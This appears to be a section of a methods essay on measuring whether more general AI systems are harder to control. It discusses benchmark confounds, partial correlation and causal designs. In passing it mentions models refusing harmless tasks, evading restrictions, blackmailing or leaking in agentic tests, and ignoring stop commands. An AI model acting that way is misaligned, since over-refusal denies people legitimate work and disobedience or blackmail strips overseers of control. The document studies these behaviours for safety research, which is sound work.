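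AgentHarm gives an agent a safe score if it refuses a harmful task, but also if it tries and fails. In Wang and colleagues' results, the safest of 18 models on AgentHarm was the small Llama 3.1 8B, which was also one of the weakest on a test of scientific knowledge. Its low capability may explain part of its safety score. A generality score based on completing tasks would then have a built-in negative correlation with this kind of controllability.

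Refusals can have the same effect. A very cautious model refuses more harmful tasks, which raises its safety score, but it also refuses some harmless ones, which lowers its coverage. Desai and colleagues found that models that were better at refusing harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. A researcher could limit this effect by recording refusals separately from failures in the generality test.

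Using the same scoring method for both tests can also raise the correlation. Desai and colleagues compared pairs of benchmarks on reasoning, comprehension and refusal. Benchmarks with the same scoring format, such as multiple choice or an AI judge, tended to correlate more strongly, and this effect was about twice as large as that of measuring the same concept. If one AI judge grades both the generality test and the controllability test, some of the correlation may come from the judge's biases.

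### Adjusting for capability

Capability can drive both scores, as when stronger models pass more tasks and are also better at evading restrictions. To check for this, a researcher can predict generality from capability, predict controllability from capability, and correlate what the predictions leave unexplained. The result is the partial correlation. With $G$ for generality, $C$ for controllability and $A$ for capability, it is

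$$r_{GC \cdot A} = \frac{r_{GC} - r_{GA}\,r_{CA}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{GA}^2)(1-r_{CA}^2)}}$$

Suppose generality correlates at −0.4 with controllability and 0.8 with capability, and capability correlates at −0.5 with controllability. The numerator of the partial correlation between generality and controllability, controlling for capability, is $-0.4 - (0.8 \times -0.5)$, which is zero. Capability can then account for the whole relationship, and systems of equal capability show no trend between generality and controllability.

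Adjustment can also reveal a relationship. In the invented example with five systems, the number of domains at or above the 50th percentile has a rank correlation of −0.05 with controllability. Adjusting for the mean percentile changes this to +0.43, so the broader systems are somewhat more controllable once overall strength is taken into account. Five systems are far too few for such a calculation, and the mean is a questionable adjustment because it uses the same percentiles as the count. A real study should measure capability with separate tests.

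Those tests have to be accurate. Suppose the capability score in the earlier case has a reliability of 0.7. Its correlations with generality and controllability shrink to 0.67 and −0.42, and the partial correlation between generality and controllability becomes −0.18 instead of zero. Nobody would take much notice of that in a sample of 13 models, but with 500 the interval would be about −0.26 to −0.09, and the researcher would confidently report a relationship that doesn't exist.

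*Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) found that such false results are most common when samples are large and reliability is moderate, with error rates approaching 100% in some cases. More data doesn't help, because the leftover correlation is real and comes from the part of capability that the test missed. The paper recommends structural equation models, which estimate measurement error together with the relationships between variables.

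The capability test may also measure the wrong kind of capability. Wang and colleagues adjusted for the combined score on two knowledge tests, MMLU and GPQA, and warn that these don't cover planning or using tools. An agent needs both to get around a restriction, so adjusting for knowledge alone could fail to remove much of capability's influence. The correlation can also depend on which models are sampled. Capability correlated at −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in 21 models, but at only −0.16 when Wang and colleagues expanded the sample to 40.

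If generality and capability are nearly the same in the sample, adjusting for capability removes almost all the variation in generality. At a correlation of 0.95, capability accounts for about 90% of that variation. If the generality score has a reliability of 0.9, the remaining 10% could all be noise. No statistical method can separate generality from capability if they don't differ in the sample, which is another reason to include strong specialists and weak generalists.

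Adjusting for capability can remove part of the effect that the researcher wants to measure. Training on many kinds of task might make a system more capable, and the extra capability might make it harder to control. The adjustment would then hide the part of generality's influence that works through capability. A study should therefore report the correlation with and without the adjustment. The adjusted correlation shows whether more general systems are harder to control at a given level of capability, and the unadjusted one shows whether they are harder to control in practice.

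### Why a correlation would not show that generality causes loss of control

A reliable negative correlation between generality and controllability, properly adjusted, could still have several explanations. Generality may make models harder to control, or training a model to respect strict limits may make it refuse some kinds of work and so reduce its coverage. Release dates could also produce the correlation. If newer models are broader and companies have also begun training them to act more independently, generality will rise as controllability falls, even if neither affects the other.

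Developers' choices could also cause the correlation. In Wang and colleagues' larger sample, models with above-average capability ranged from almost never avoiding blackmail and leaks to always avoiding them. Which company developed a model explained a substantial part of the differences in safety that capability did not. A company that builds broad assistants and invests little in safety training would contribute to a negative correlation even if breadth did no harm.

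Comparing models within one company's family removes some of these differences. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), a benchmark on human rights, found that moving from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Claude Opus 4.8 raised the capability score by 0.71 points and lowered the safety score by 0.09. Moving from Gemini 3 Flash to Gemini 3.1 Pro raised capability by 0.61 and safety by 0.11. The safety score changed little in either family. But two models from the same company can differ in size, training data and safety training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of capability. It also doesn't measure generality.

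An experiment would give better evidence of cause. A developer could give several copies of one model the same amount of further training, some on five kinds of task and others on fifty. All the copies would get the same safety training, and testers would check that they ended up with similar average ability. If the copies trained on more kinds of task then obeyed fewer stop commands, breadth would be the likely reason. The experiment would need several copies of each kind, because training runs with the same setup can produce models that behave differently.

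Even this would show only an effect on obedience in a test. Whether people lose control of a system in use also depends on what it has permission to do, who monitors it and whether they can still switch it off. A broad system that sometimes ignores a stop command may be easy to contain if it can only draft text, while a narrow system that runs a power grid could do serious damage the first time it disobeys.
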